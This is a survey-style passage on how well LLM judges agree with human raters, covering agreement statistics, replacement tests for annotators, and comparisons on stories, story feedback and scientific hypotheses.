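*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study whose title states its finding, uses κ to compare each judge's single verdicts with people's votes. It separately checks whether the judge and the people reach the same conclusion about which system is better. In the main test, people's votes produced a statistically clear winner for only 23 of the 33 pairs of systems, so there was no clear human conclusion for a judge to match on the other ten.

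### The ceiling set by disagreement among experts

Experts disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge will not reach a correlation of 1 with them. In the five-story example, the average τ between two editors is 0.47, while the judge's τ with each editor is 0.6. By this measure, the judge agrees with the editors more than they agree with each other, although 0.6 would seem mediocre without that comparison.

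A standard result puts a number on the ceiling. Assume that each expert's score is a view that all the experts share plus an independent error, and that the scores of two experts correlate at r on average. A judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would then correlate with the average of m experts at

√(mr / (1 + (m − 1)r))

If the scores of individual experts correlate with each other at r = 0.4, the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is 0.63 with one expert, 0.82 with the average of three and 0.93 with the average of ten. A judge's correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum if it was measured against one expert, but well below it if it was measured against the average of ten.

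The assumption that experts' differences are independent errors often fails for stories. If half the editors love ornate prose and half hate it, they differ in taste, and adding more editors produces an average that matches nobody's taste. The calculation then measures how well a judge matches that average, which may not be the kind of agreement people want to measure.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for an expert

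*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace an expert. No value of τ or κ can determine this. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

One test compares an LLM judge with each human expert in turn. For example, three editors and the judge might each score 100 stories. The test checks, for each story, whether the judge's score or the first editor's score is closer to the scores of the other two editors. If the judge is at least as close on 70 stories and the first editor on 75, with 45 ties counted for both, the editor leads by 5 percentage points. A t-test then checks whether this lead is reliably smaller than an allowance, ε, which represents the money and effort that the judge saves. With ε set at 20 points, the judge wins against the first editor.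 The same comparison is repeated for the other two editors, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the three.

So a judge can win even if it is slightly worse than the editor, as it was here. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 20 points when the raters are experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. This makes economic sense, but the standard is then loosest where the judge replaces the most knowledgeable people.

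They tried six models from the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. Even on datasets where a model passed, results differed widely between the qualities that people had rated. On replies to queer teenagers who wanted emotional support, every model passed for sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities.

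The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking of judges. On SummEval, a set of expert-rated summaries, a small Mistral model's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. But when one expert was excluded and the judge was compared with the rest, the Mistral model was at least as close to them as the excluded expert in 62% of cases, and GPT-4o in 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced scores. When most summaries get nearly the same mark, a judge that always gives that mark is usually close to the experts, even though it can hardly tell a good summary from a bad one.

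The original test requires the same people to rate the whole sample, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's to form a mixed panel, and compares the agreement within the two panels. The measure is Krippendorff's α, which works for any number of raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The judge passes if the mixed panel's disagreement (1 − α) is reliably less than 1.1 times the human panel's. For example, if the human panel's α is 0.60, the mixed panel's must be reliably above 0.56.

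The 18 models tested include recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 20 datasets, 35.3% of model-dataset pairs passed with the default prompt, and 47.3% passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Whether a model passed depended most on the task. All the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion, where agreement among three people was 0.31 and replacing one of them with an LLM judge lowered it to 0.18 or less.

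One of the datasets has correct answers, so the test itself can be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that labelled images at least as accurately as people did, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test has two limits that matter for creative work. First, when people barely agree, a judge can pass by answering at random, which started to happen in simulations once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that. Second, the test favours majority taste. In simulations with two groups of raters, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Researchers who care about both groups can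 run the test on each group separately if they know which group each rater belongs to.

### When several ratings are defensible

The statistics described so far assume that each rater has one answer. But an editor asked whether an ending is hopeful, yes or no, may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because it can occur with a single rater.

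Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question about a story's ending, 20% of editors would accept only "yes", 50% would accept only "no", and 30% would accept either. If everyone must choose one answer and the 30% split evenly, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". A second ending, for which 35% would accept only "yes" and 65% only "no", would get the same result, so no analysis of the forced answers can tell the two endings apart. If the editors could tick every answer they found reasonable, the first ending would get 50% for "yes" and 80% for "no", while the second would still get 35% and 65%.

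This affects the choice of judge because models and people may break such ties differently. A judge could agree with the editors about which answers are reasonable, but always say "no" when both "yes" and "no" are acceptable. Its forced answers would then be 20% "yes" instead of 35%, and it would score lower in a standard agreement study. Another judge could match the 35% by chance.

Guerdan and colleagues compared judges chosen by the standard method with judges chosen using ratings that allow several answers. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The standard method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the several-answer ratings. In one analysis of toxic comments, the judge that ranked first by the new measure ranked second to last by the standard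 one.

That example, however, depends on an assumption about how many of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". An early version of the analysis needed this assumption because the raters had given only forced answers. If the share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, as under the standard method. If it was 30% or more, Mistral Small was the best. The argument that forced answers lose information is solid, but measuring how much this changes the choice of judge in practice requires ratings that researchers seldom collect.

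The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. In the group's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as good for selecting judges as three without it.

### Agreement between two judges

Checking a judge against another judge avoids the expense of collecting expert ratings. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained open models to write research reports, using an LLM judge's scores as part of the reward. To find out how much the choice of judge mattered, they had two judge models rank the same three responses to each of 45 open-ended tasks and calculated τ between the rankings.

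The mean τ across the 45 tasks was 0.674. The judges gave identical rankings on 28 tasks (τ = 1), ordered one pair differently on 12 (τ = 1/3), and ordered two pairs differently on 5 (τ = −1/3). The judges agreed far more often than expected by chance, since two random rankings of three items match one time in six. Xie and colleagues found that the disagreements mostly involved responses with close scores. They concluded that the choice of judge affects some close cases but doesn't materially change their comparisons.

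This is evidence that the scores don't depend heavily on one particular model. The comparison included no human rankings, so it doesn't show whether the scores are right. If both judges give higher scores to long reports with many headings, they will agree whether or not readers like such reports.

Agreement between judges sets an upper limit on how accurate they can both be, but no lower limit. The two judges disagreed on 22 of 135 pairs. One of them must be wrong about each of those pairs, so at least one judge is wrong about 11 or more pairs, which is 8% of the total. Both could also be wrong about any of the 113 pairs on which they agreed. A judge's agreement with itself likewise sets only an upper limit, and it is often imperfect. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges give inconsistent ratings when they assess the same text more than once.

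*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* includes a better check, based on human votes, of whether judges err together. If three judges each disagree with people on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of pairs. A much higher rate means the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Iyengar found on mathematics problems.

### What JUDGE-BENCH found across 20 datasets

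The broadest comparison of judges with human raters is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 rated items. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the human raters' original instructions, where these still existed. GPT-4o agreed best with the human raters on average, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.50 on graded ratings and a κ of 0.28 on categories, but the individual results varied widely around these averages.

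| Dataset and what people judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | Upper bound from human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in solutions to school mathematics problems | ρ | 0.82 | not available |
| Generated recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Which response follows an instruction | κ | 0.84 | not available |
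| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The upper bound is the agreement between one person's ratings and everyone's combined ratings. GPT-4o exceeded it on the recipes, which is possible because the bound describes a typical individual, and a judge that predicts the group's average can agree with the combined ratings more closely than any one member does.

The models did well on fairly definite properties, such as whether an answer followed an instruction or a step in a calculation was valid. For how engaging a text was, the property closest to what a judge of stories has to assess, every model's ratings had a low correlation with human ratings. Agreement was lowest for toxicity and safety, with some results below chance. This was partly because models often refused to answer or gave explanations instead of ratings, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable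 replies with random ones.

On graded ratings, every model correlated better with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, though they call this speculative. The comparison averages over datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. On one set of conversations that both groups rated for safety, GPT-4o's κ was similar with experts (−0.20) and crowd workers (−0.22). Still, the pattern is a reason not to present a judge as a substitute for experts if it has been validated only against crowd workers.

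All the models also agreed with people more about human-written texts than about model-written texts, which developers mostly use judges to evaluate.

These models date from 2024. Current ones are much stronger, but differences between tasks seem to remain, since about half the combinations in the more recent AltRA-Test results failed even with the best prompts. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge on the specific task before using it. They add that people and models can agree because they share biases, so the human ratings may need checking too.

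### What a validation report should disclose

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, turn advice of this kind into 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. They draw on measurement theory, in which validity depends on how scores are interpreted in a particular setting. On this view, correlation with human ratings is one kind of evidence for validity, and a judge validated on news summaries has to be validated again before it scores stories.

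Several of the questions cover details needed to repeat the study: the model's version and access date, the full prompt, and how raw outputs were turned into final scores. Others concern the people involved, including whose values the criteria reflect. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask for a breakdown of results instead of a single average, and for a test set that includes difficult cases as well as a random sample.

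A useful report of a rank correlation would also give the number of items and prompts, a confidence interval, how the researchers chose the pairs and counted ties, and how well the experts agreed with one another. Readers need these details to compare a τ of 0.55 with other results, because the same figure could come from an excellent judge on hard pairs or a poor one on easy pairs.

Readers can easily overlook the question of which models, prompts and settings the developers tried. Suppose a developer tests ten prompts on the five stories and reports the best result. If the ten rankings were random and independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one reached a τ of 0.6, compared with 12% for a single prompt. Prompts for the same model produce similar rankings, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing a judge and measuring its agreement on the same ratings still tends to overstate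 how good it is. Developers can avoid this by choosing the judge on one set of expert ratings and reporting its agreement on another.

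## Stories: judges compared with readers and writers

Before LLM judges became common, researchers asked people to rate machine-written stories, and the people often disagreed. For HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories by human authors and ten story-generating programs, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) had three crowd workers rate each story on six criteria. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) lists the raters' agreement as intraclass correlations of 0.56 for complexity, 0.48 for relevance to the prompt, 0.46 for engagement, 0.34 for empathy, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise.

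The mean of these figures, 0.40, measures the reliability of the average of three ratings. The ratings of two individual workers would correlate at only about 0.18, so even a judge that reproduced the workers' shared view perfectly would correlate with the three-worker average at about 0.63.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a set of psychological tests from the 1960s, into 14 yes-or-no tests of a story, such as whether its ending feels earned. Ten experts in creative writing applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The models' stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professionals' stories. When language models judged the stories with the same tests, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. Those judges date from 2023 and current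 models are far stronger, but this is still one of the few direct comparisons between LLM judges and professional writers on whole stories.

### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

Ratings from professional writers are too expensive to collect by the thousand. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses votes that readers had already cast on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post prompts, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. When two stories answer the same prompt, their upvotes indicate which one readers preferred. LitBench has 2,480 such pairs for testing, all posted since January 2023, and 43,827 older pairs for training. The stories average about 550 words.

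Raw upvote counts are a poor measure of preference because older stories have had more time to collect upvotes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later, so extra time online cannot explain its lead. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always picking the longer one. To prevent this, they removed pairs until the longer story won half the time.

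These controls mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing control levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another, trained on about a million pairs with the timing control but without the length control, levelled off at 70% and nearly always gave the longer story the higher score.

One prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer draws back velvet curtains and performs to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing story, Satan kills God in an asylum. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a joke, while losers often felt dry or had too many characters. Grammatical mistakes did not usually distinguish winners from losers.

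The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the story with more upvotes in 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 70% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 58%. After training on the LitBench pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, the Llama model reached 78%. Its five-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test set has 2,480 pairs.

The trained model's lead is harder to interpret. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts, some about which story was better written and others about which would get more upvotes on Reddit, and kept the one that worked best for each family of models. A judge given the second kind of prompt is predicting votes, which may differ from its own view of quality. The trained model had tens of thousands of examples of how this forum votes, so it could have learned the forum's habits as well as what makes stories good more generally.

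The highest accuracy a judge could reach on these pairs is also unknown. A story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10, though a few different readers could have reversed the result. No judge could reliably predict the winner of such pairs, so 78% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

### Why written reasoning lowered accuracy

Fein and colleagues also trained generative judges. One that answered only "A" or "B" reached 78% accuracy, about the same as the Bradley–Terry model. When they trained a judge to write its reasons first, accuracy fell to 72%. They argue that step-by-step reasoning helps in mathematics and code but adds noise when judging how good a story is.

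Another possible explanation is that the trained judge picked up GPT-4.1's tendencies along with its reasoning. The judge learned to reason from examples that GPT-4.1 had written, and GPT-4.1 was right on only 70% of the pairs when it acted as a judge itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether developers should let an ordinary prompted judge reason, because the study required every prompted judge to write an explanation before giving a verdict.

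What the judges discussed in their explanations was mostly unrelated to how often they were right, except that they were right about 15% more often when they discussed the plot.

### The best and worst of 64 generated stories

People wrote the Reddit stories, but developers mostly want judges for stories written by models. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and scored them with the trained Llama reward model. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers then compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The 46 workers were from the United States and Britain.

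The workers preferred the reward model's top story 56.4% of the time and its bottom story 43.6%. A preprint of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) had given these figures as 57% and 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

Fein and colleagues take the result as evidence that the reward model generalises to new stories. The evidence is weak, because the test made the task as easy as it could be by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories. If the scores follow a bell curve, those two stories lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If readers' ratings also follow a bell curve, and the model's scores correlated at just 0.3 with an individual reader's ratings, the reader would prefer the higher-scoring story in about 85% of these comparisons. The observed 56.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05.

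The alternative to the top story in a best-of-64 search is an ordinary draft, not the worst one. On the same assumptions, a reader would prefer the top story to a random draft about 53% of the time. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because 40 prompts with 10 to 13 votes each leave a sampling error of more than two points, even if every vote is independent.

The reward model may be only part of the reason for this result. If the 64 stories for a prompt were much alike, readers may have had little reason to prefer one to another. But a developer who runs a best-of-N search has this same kind of sample, and an accuracy of 78% on Reddit pairs would have been a poor predictor of the result.

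### Rating the structure of very short stories

Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a universally good story, so they chose narrower qualities to rate. In their task, a model gets a five-sentence story and a change to one event, and must rewrite the ending to fit. In one example, Kimmy is flying to Paris with classmates. The change is that the plane crashes and kills everyone on board, but a bad rewrite still has Kimmy shopping and visiting museums.

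Raters gave each retelling four scores. Three covered whether it was free of contradictions ("logical"), whether its events were causally connected ("rational"), and whether it was as complete as the original. The fourth, "narrativity", was based on the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five stages of a plot: a stable situation, a disruption, someone noticing the disruption, an attempt to repair it, and a new stable situation. The more of these stages a rater could find, the higher the score.

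Three of the paper's authors rated 200 retellings without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the average correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each person's ratings and the median of the other two, and the correlation between Gemini 3 Flash's scores and the median of all three.

| Quality | Average person | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rational | 0.46 | 0.39 |
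| Complete | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Gemini was about as good as a fourth rater would have been. Its correlation is slightly higher than a person's, but Gemini was compared with the median of three ratings and each person with the median of two. The median of three contains less noise, so anyone's ratings would correlate with it more closely. If a person's ratings correlate at 0.40 with the average of two other people's, they should correlate at about 0.44 with the average of three. This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages, but the increase is large enough to account for Gemini's whole lead.

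That is still useful, though the raters did not agree closely with one another. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks for something else he can afford. Two raters found this perfectly logical, and one of them explained that Evan might have forgotten the bicycle money but still have some cash on him. The third gave it the lowest score, because someone without money can't afford anything. Both readings are reasonable, so any score a judge gives will disagree with at least one rater. The raters were split even though the question was about logic in a five-sentence story, where one might expect taste to matter least.

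### Creative writing with a rubric for every task

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Its benchmark gives models a chain of linked tasks from different fields, such as solving a geometry problem, planning a trip and then writing something. Three annotators scored 200 of the creative-writing answers, using the same rubrics as the judge, Claude Opus 4.7. The judge's scores correlated with the annotators' average at a Spearman's ρ of 0.82. With the scores reduced to pass or fail, the judge and the annotators agreed on 88.5% of answers (κ = 0.76).

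Much of this writing is unlike fiction. One task asks for ten product ideas that combine a Honda Civic with a Tesla. Another, listed under storytelling, asks for an email of 120 to 150 words that tells a manager about a trip and reproduces the hotel's identifier and the remaining budget exactly. The sample rubric for a story about an international crisis gives creativity and engagement 20 points out of 100, and depth of analysis and accuracy 30 each.

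The same three-annotator check gave a ρ of 0.87 for recalling details from earlier in a task and 0.90 for following instructions, so the judge agreed with people only slightly less on creative writing than on tasks with more definite answers.

### Feedback on stories from people who write or edit

A judge can also assess feedback on a story instead of the story. For *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) recruited five native English speakers with writing or editing experience. Each rated 600 pieces of model-written feedback on whether it addressed the story's biggest problem, was specific to the story, gave the writer something to act on, and was constructive overall.

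Stahl and colleagues compared these ratings with two kinds of automatic score. One came from small reward models, each trained on an earlier set of human ratings of a single quality. The other came from a panel of three much larger prompted judges, which compared two pieces of feedback and voted for the better one. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

| Quality | Trained reward model | Panel of prompted judges |
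|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Specificity | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Actionability | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Constructiveness overall | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The gap is widest for actionability, 0.42 to 0.23, but the panel never scored actionability. Its members judged only which feedback was better, and Stahl and colleagues correlated that single verdict with all four human ratings. The reward models scored each quality separately. The fairest comparison is therefore the bottom row, where the panel is only slightly behind.

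The reward models also agreed much less with these five writers and editors than with the ratings they had been developed on. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.53 for specificity and from 0.65 to 0.42 for actionability. The new raters also had different instructions and read feedback from different models, so the drop may not be due only to the change of raters.

The five raters did not agree closely with one another either (Krippendorff's α was 0.31). Their ratings of overall constructiveness followed their ratings of actionability most closely and those of specificity least. A judge that rewards feedback for quoting the story would therefore miss most of what the raters valued.

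### Why the agreement figures differ so much

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit readers, through upvotes | Pairs of human-written stories | 73% (prompted), 78% (trained) |
| Fein and colleagues | 46 crowd workers | Best and worst of 64 generated stories | 56.4% (trained) |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of the researchers | Retellings of five-sentence stories | ρ = 0.44 (prompted) |
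| Stahl and colleagues | Five people with writing or editing experience | Feedback on stories | r = 0.38 (prompted), 0.43 (trained) |
| He and colleagues | Three annotators | Short creative-writing tasks | ρ = 0.82 (prompted) |

The rubric is the obvious explanation for the agreement of 0.82, though sharing a rubric cannot be enough by itself. The people and the judge had the same list of points to award for each task, and several points concerned things that are fairly easy to see. Liu and colleagues also gave their raters and judges common definitions, with examples, but agreement was about half as high. Their definitions left more room for interpretation, as the case of Evan's bicycle showed.

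The range of quality probably matters at least as much. He and colleagues drew their 200 answers from 12 models, whose overall scores on the benchmark ran from 11% to 75%, so many of the differences were probably easy to see. If a judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.82 over a wide range, and its errors are equally large for good and bad answers, the correlation would fall to about 0.43 among answers whose quality varies only a third as much. That is close to what Liu and colleagues found, so a narrower range could account for the whole difference.

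LitBench's results fit this explanation. The reward model did well on stories by thousands of different people and badly on stories by two closely related models. The switch from human to machine writing could also have caused the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

The third possible explanation is the raters. Claude Opus 4.7's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the average of three people's scores, which is possible only if those people agree fairly well among themselves. If their errors are independent, any two of them must correlate at about 0.44 or more, compared with about 0.18 for HANNA's crowd workers. The annotators in He and colleagues' study may have been more careful, or they may have had clearer rubrics and more obvious differences to rate. To find out, someone would have to give the same raters the same stories with and without a rubric,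 then repeat the test on drafts from a single model. For now, the 0.82 is best read as agreement about whether an answer met the requirements of the task.

### Do experts and lay readers like different stories?

Upvotes and crowd workers' judgments are both evidence of what lay readers think. Fein and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that a story can win upvotes for a joke, a well-known author or a lucky posting time as much as for good writing. They add that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The votes still have some value, but predicting them does not show that a judge agrees with editors or novelists.

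The LitBench reward model did poorly on collections labelled by experts. It chose the preferred text in 47.2% of 144 pairs from *Art or Artifice?* and in 47.8% of 1,210 pairs from LAMP-Test, a set of edited drafts. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. It did better on Style-Mimic, with 66.8% of 301 pairs. The reward model learned from complete stories by people, while the expert collections consist largely of machine-written text and edits to it. It might have failed on those texts even if Reddit readers had labelled them, so the low scores don't establish that Reddit readers and experts have different tastes.

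*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) provides better evidence by modelling individual readers. It combined five public sets of story ratings by critics, students and lay readers, and estimated which features of a text each reader rewarded. The readers fell into two groups, one of mostly non-experts who put more weight on readability and richness of language, and one of mostly experts who put more weight on how themes develop and how the emotional tone changes. The groups overlap, so expertise predicts a reader's taste only roughly. This split would explain why studies that recruit different readers disagree about whether people prefer AI stories. A similar difference may partly explain why the judges in JUDGE-BENCH agreed better with lay raters than with experts.

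Some studies avoid questions of taste by labelling each text according to whether a human or a model wrote it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, counted human-written plots as creative and model-written ones as uncreative. An LLM judge gave the human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the model-written ones 2.02. The spread of the scores implies that a random human plot would outscore a random model-written one roughly three times in four. This is a respectable result, but many of the human plots were film synopses, which a language model may recognise. The result also doesn't show whether the judge can tell a good human plot from a bad one. Lu and colleagues found the judge unstable when they changed the prompt.

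### Whether average taste is the right target

Training a judge on pooled preferences assumes that the average preference is worth predicting. Fein and colleagues defend this assumption in their preprint by arguing that tastes converge, so averaging mostly removes noise. Creative-writing programmes assign much the same books, and the psychologist Teresa Amabile found in 1982 that expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose.

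An average rating can be very stable even when individual readers agree very little. If two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.18, as in HANNA, the average of 20 readers still has a reliability of about 0.81, so a second group of 20 from the same population would produce nearly the same ranking. This shows that the population has an average taste, but not that many of its members share it.

In LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a story's success was sustained first-person narration, which counted against it. Some readers presumably love first-person stories, but an average of all readers' votes can hide their preference. A judge trained on these votes would tend to mark such stories down for everyone, and training it on more votes would only make it more confident in doing so.

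Liu and colleagues object to universal criteria on similar grounds. They point out that researchers often score every story for suspense and entertainment, even though a soothing bedtime story shouldn't be suspenseful and a story about genocide shouldn't be entertaining. Stahl and colleagues raise the same worry about their own reward models, which follow the consensus of a particular set of annotators and so could discourage dialect, unusual styles and storytelling traditions that the annotators did not know.

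Both sides can be right about different uses. A website that features popular stories on its front page needs a forecast of the average vote, and a judge trained on upvotes provides one. A literary magazine needs judgments that reflect its editors' taste, which may differ from the average on the stories they most want to publish. The average reader's opinion may also be the wrong standard for a writer who wants feedback on an experimental story.

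A developer could train separate judges for groups of readers with different tastes, or one judge whose prompt describes the reader. Either would need data that records which readers preferred which stories. Upvote totals omit this, so nobody can tell from them whether a story with 50 votes pleased all kinds of readers a little or one kind a great deal.

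## Scientific ideas: judges compared with researchers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate AI-generated hypotheses about a scientific puzzle they had just written a paper on, then checked whether LLM judges rated the hypotheses the same way. Few people are better placed to judge such hypotheses than these researchers. The study drew on thousands of scientists, whereas earlier comparisons had relied on small groups.

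### Authors rate hypotheses about their own puzzles

The survey started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Bao and colleagues left out the main preprint server for computing and mathematics because its papers are standard training data, and a model might remember the authors' hypotheses. For each remaining paper, a language model extracted the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses, and a filter discarded puzzles that revealed those hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses, given only the puzzle and background facts.

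Each participating author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. After careless responses were removed, there were 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, with each set covering one scientist's ratings of one hypothesis.

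Three prompted judges rated the same hypotheses with the same rubric and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings at more than 0.35 on any quality. Deep Research came closest. A persona based on the scientist's own ideas helped in most settings but did not significantly help Deep Research.

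The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low marks, while the judges rated almost everything as acceptable. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use the extremes raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

A correlation of 0.35 may understate how good the judges were, for two reasons. Some scientists mark everything harshly, and a judge can't know which ones do. Each set of ratings also came from a single person, which lowers the highest correlation any judge could reach. If two scientists' ratings of the same hypotheses would correlate at 0.3, that maximum would be about 0.55. The survey didn't directly measure agreement between scientists, because each one rated a custom set of hypotheses.

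Bao and colleagues also took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each pair rated by one scientist, and checked whether a judge preferred the same hypothesis as the scientist. A judge's harshness doesn't matter in this test because it affects both hypotheses equally. When they converted the judges' separate ratings into preferences, the judges matched the scientists on novelty in only 30% to 43% of pairs. These figures are probably below 50% because a judge that gives both hypotheses the same score gets no credit for the pair, so they don't show that judges prefer less novel ideas.

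Asking a judge directly which hypothesis was better avoided most ties, and accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. If ratings follow a bell curve, 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, so the judges look about as weak on this test, where harshness can't affect the result. Their preferences also changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

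Other automatic measures of novelty did no better. Bao and colleagues tested four kinds, and all were near chance: overlap in word sequences, distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), how improbable the text is according to a language model, and three leading general-purpose reward models.

The judges also rated the AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The averages were 7.30 against 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini. This could be a bias, but the authors never rated their own hypotheses, so there is no human comparison. The models may really have proposed more unusual ideas, since, unlike the authors, they did not have to carry out the study afterwards.

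### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also had enough ratings to train their own judge, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on the scientists' preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss with an extra term for the size of the gap between two ratings. In biology, it agreed with the scientist on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In the social sciences, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%.

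The paper compares these results with agreement among peer reviewers. In data on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two independent reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of pairs. The trained judge did better, but the reviewers assessed complete papers, mostly in other fields, and may have disagreed about the writing or the experiments. A fairer benchmark would be how often a second biologist agrees with the author when rating the same five hypotheses, but nobody knows that rate.

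The trained judges' advantage over prompted judges also depends on the baseline. Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 percentage points over a general-purpose reward model, but that model was close to guessing. The Deep Research judge, when it compared pairs directly, reached 61% on novelty, 59% on feasibility and 61% on probability. The biology model beat it by 8, 3 and 6 points. A version trained on all fields together reached 62% or 63% on novelty in every field, only one or two points above the Deep Research judge. A trained judge still has the practical advantage of scoring each hypothesis separately, so the wording of a comparison doesn't matter.

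A single "quality" score would hide a conflict between novelty and feasibility in these data. A model trained only on novelty ratings did worse than guessing on feasibility, getting 41% to 49% of pairs right. Scientists evidently often found the more novel hypotheses less feasible. Novelty also mattered less to them than probability, despite the attention novelty gets in AI research. A hypothesis rated one point higher for probability scored about 0.31 points higher on willingness to pursue, compared with 0.12 for a point of novelty.

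Authors know their own puzzles well, but they aren't neutral. They rated hypotheses similar to their own as more feasible, more likely to be true and less novel. An idea that an author has already had won't seem new to that author, though it might to others in the field. Part of the gap between judges and authors may therefore come from what each author had already thought of, which a judge without a persona had no information about.

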